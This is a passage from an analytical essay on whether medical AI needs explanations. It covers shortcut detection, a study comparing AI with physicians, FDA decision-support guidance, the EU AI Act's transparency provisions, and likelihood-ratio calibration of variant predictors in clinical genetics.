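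Ordinary validation missed the asthma rule, and it can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital in the test. But more careful validation can catch a lot. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues tested a network that detects collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not.

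A radiologist who suspected that drains might matter and was willing to label them found this without needing a heat map. But validation finds weak spots only in the groups that somebody thinks to test. A developer who doesn't suspect that drains matter could learn that they do from a set of heat maps, then measure how much performance suffers by splitting the test results as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did.

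Developers can use explanations to look for shortcuts in a model without producing one for each patient. Regulators therefore have reason to ask developers how they looked for shortcuts, but this use doesn't justify putting a heat map on every doctor's screen. Trials of explanations support this conclusion, since few clinicians used heat maps to catch a biased model.

### When the AI is better than the doctor

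Recent evidence weakens an assumption behind most arguments for explanations, that a doctor who understands the AI's answer can improve on it. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

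Suppose a physician reviews the AI's answers to the hard cases. Let *c* be the share of its wrong answers that she corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Her review raises accuracy only if

$$0.17\,c > 0.83\,s, \qquad \frac{c}{s} > 4.9$$

If a clinician reviewing the AI's answers spoils 5% of the right ones, she has to correct at least 24% of the wrong ones to break even. Replacing the AI's answer whenever she disagrees would lower accuracy to her own 36%. To break even on the emergency cases, she has to be four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

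An explanation could help a physician evaluate an AI's diagnosis if it gives her something that is easier to check than the diagnosis is to make. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease can confirm that the AI read a blood result correctly and order the test that would confirm or rule out the disease, without knowing how the AI arrived at the idea. An explanation that asks her to judge whether the AI's reasoning sounds right is much less useful, because she mostly can't solve these cases herself.

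The study also leaves out some of the work that doctors do. In a simulated case, the AI gets its answers from a written record, but real patients forget things, and staff sometimes enter results under the wrong name. A doctor at the bedside can catch these mistakes even if the AI is better at diagnosis. The study also compared the AI with generalists, and a specialist might do better on a hard case in her own field. Human review may well remain worthwhile, but a rule that relies on it should come with evidence that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

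### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the software meets four criteria set by Congress. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains how it interprets them. To escape device regulation, the software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment;
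2. work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results;
3. support the judgement of a health professional without replacing it;
4. let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The fourth criterion, which resembles a duty to explain, does not affect most models in this field. The FDA counts a genetic sequence as a pattern, so software that interprets a patient's DNA fails the first criterion, as does software that interprets X-rays. Both remain devices regardless of how good their explanations are.

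The fourth criterion matters for software that reads patient records. The FDA recommends that developers describe, in plain language, the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The software should also tell the doctor about missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. The agency adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. This is the closest it comes to asking for an explanation of a single prediction. Developers may sometimes need usability tests to show whether doctors can work with the information. None of these recommendations involves testing whether an explanation matches what the model computed.

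Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA points out that time pressure also makes people more likely to follow automated advice. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if the program meets the other criteria. But a program that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours is still regulated as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained where "time-critical" begins.

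The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises companies that the more opaque their software is to doctors, the more likely the FDA is to treat it as a device. This gives companies a reason to make their software look understandable. Software should get that advantage if it gives a faithful account of a readable model, but not if it gives only a plausible list of reasons from a separate explanation method. The guidance has no test for telling the two apart.

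Black-box models can still reach the US market as medical devices, which the FDA judges mainly on safety and effectiveness. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles that encourage developers to share a model's logic "when available", which allows for models whose logic nobody can state.

### What the EU requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many AI medical devices, which qualify through the product laws listed in Annex I, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) confirms that medical devices stayed under the full high-risk rules when the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

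Three provisions bear on explanations. The "deployer" in them is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Enough transparency for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 14 | Design that lets people oversee the system, interpret its output and override it | The same dates |
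| Article 86 | For a person affected by certain decisions, an explanation from the deployer | 2 August 2026 (Annex III only) |

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of accuracy against which the provider tested it. They must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". The instructions must also be correct, so a provider that made false claims about its explanations could be in breach, but nothing obliges it to test the explanations for faithfulness.

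The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output too readily. There is evidence that explanations can increase this tendency, so a hospital that adds a heat map to meet the first requirement could make the second harder to meet.

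The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. A hospital could satisfy this without describing how the model weighed its inputs. The right covers only Annex III uses, which exclude ordinary diagnostic devices.

The health uses listed in Annex III (European Union, 2024) include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, triaging emergency patients, and pricing health insurance. In the European Commission's examples, a system that evaluates whether someone is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, as long as nobody uses its output to decide who gets access.

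The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates for Articles 13 and 14. It left Article 86 on the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed. The right to explanation is therefore formally in force, but it is doubtful how much anyone can use it before December 2027.

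Devices already on sale may stay exempt for longer. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its start date must meet the new duties only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will relax requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, because a product law, such as the one on medical devices, already gives equivalent protection.

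In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned in September that a reform of medical device law could remove medical devices from most of the Act. RAPS reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee kept most of the Commission's original proposal.

European data protection law comes closest to requiring faithfulness. It gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that this information must describe the procedure and principles actually applied. An invented rationale would fail that standard, though the court set no technical test for detecting one. The right rarely helps patients, because a doctor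 usually makes the final decision.

None of these US or EU rules requires testing whether an explanation is faithful. A regulator could close this gap by requiring any company that sells explanations with its predictions to report how they compared with random order on a deletion test, and whether they changed when the company scrambled the model. The rule would not require every model to come with explanations, so a company without faithful ones could leave them out.

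### How clinical genetics weighs a computed score

Genetic laboratories have used computed predictions for years without settling whether the predictions need explanations. When a laboratory decides whether a variant causes disease, it combines evidence such as how common the variant is, whether it is inherited along with the disease in families, and its effects in laboratory tests. Under the 2015 standards from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology, a computed prediction counts only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest grade.

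In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) worked out how much weight to give predictions about missense variants, which change one building block of a protein. Their study led to new recommendations from ClinGen, a US-funded programme that refines how laboratories apply the ACMG standards.

The method compares variants that experts have already classified as disease-causing (pathogenic) or harmless (benign). For any score *s*, the likelihood ratio is

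$$\text{LR}(s) = \frac{\text{share of pathogenic variants that score near } s}{\text{share of benign variants that score near } s}$$

Suppose that 116 of 1,000 known pathogenic variants score close to 0.8 on some predictor, and that 20 of 1,000 known benign variants do. These counts are invented, but they give a realistic ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{0.116}{0.020} = 5.8$$

A score of 0.8 is thus 5.8 times as common among pathogenic variants as among benign ones. It would be a mistake to conclude that a new variant with this score is probably pathogenic, although 116 of the 136 known variants with the score are. Half of the variants in this comparison are pathogenic, but Pejaver and colleagues estimated that only 4.41% of the rare missense variants a laboratory might encounter are. The odds before seeing the score are therefore 0.0441/0.9559, or 0.046, and the score multiplies them:

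$$0.046 \times 5.8 = 0.27, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{0.27}{1 + 0.27} = 21\%$$

The score has raised the probability from about 4% to 21%, which is useful but far from a diagnosis. On the scale Pejaver and colleagues used, a ratio of at least 2.41 counts as supporting evidence, 5.79 as moderate and 33.5 as strong. They set each predictor's cut-offs cautiously to allow for uncertainty in the ratios. For REVEL, scores from 0.773 up to 0.932 count as moderate evidence, and higher scores count as strong.

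If a laboratory experiment then provides strong evidence that the variant damages the protein, the odds rise by another factor of 33.5, to about 9. The probability is now 90%, the usual threshold for calling a variant "likely pathogenic", which neither the score nor the experiment would have reached alone.

Multiplying ratios in this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Two predictors that both rely on evolutionary conservation are not independent, so ClinGen tells laboratories to choose one predictor in advance instead of picking the most convenient score afterwards. ClinGen also limits how much a predictor's score can add to evidence that the variant lies in a critical part of the protein, because the score may already reflect that location.

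This procedure does not require understanding how the predictor works. In a follow-up study, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) calibrated more tools, including the neural networks AlphaMissense and ESM1b, and found that their highest scores can count as strong evidence of pathogenicity. Laboratories can use these black boxes because they know roughly how strong the evidence from a given score is. EVEE's pathogenicity score would need the same calibration before a laboratory could give it a weight, and EVEE's written explanations would not change that weight.

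An explanation might help expose weaknesses in calibration. The ratio is an average over many genes, so a score may be weaker evidence in a gene where the predictor works poorly. The expert classifications may also be based partly on older predictors, as may the ClinVar labels used to test EVEE. If a geneticist knew that a score came almost entirely from conservation, she could tell when she was about to count conservation twice.

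Hospitals could calibrate a heat map in the same way, by treating its appearance as evidence about whether the AI's answer is right. In the earlier example of faithful maps, a sensible-looking map had a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. To measure the real ratio, a hospital would need past cases with confirmed diagnoses, including enough that the AI got wrong. Radiologists would have to rate the maps without knowing which cases the AI got wrong. Doctors could then use the ratio to decide how much weight to give a sensible-looking map, though a high ratio would not prove that the maps are faithful.
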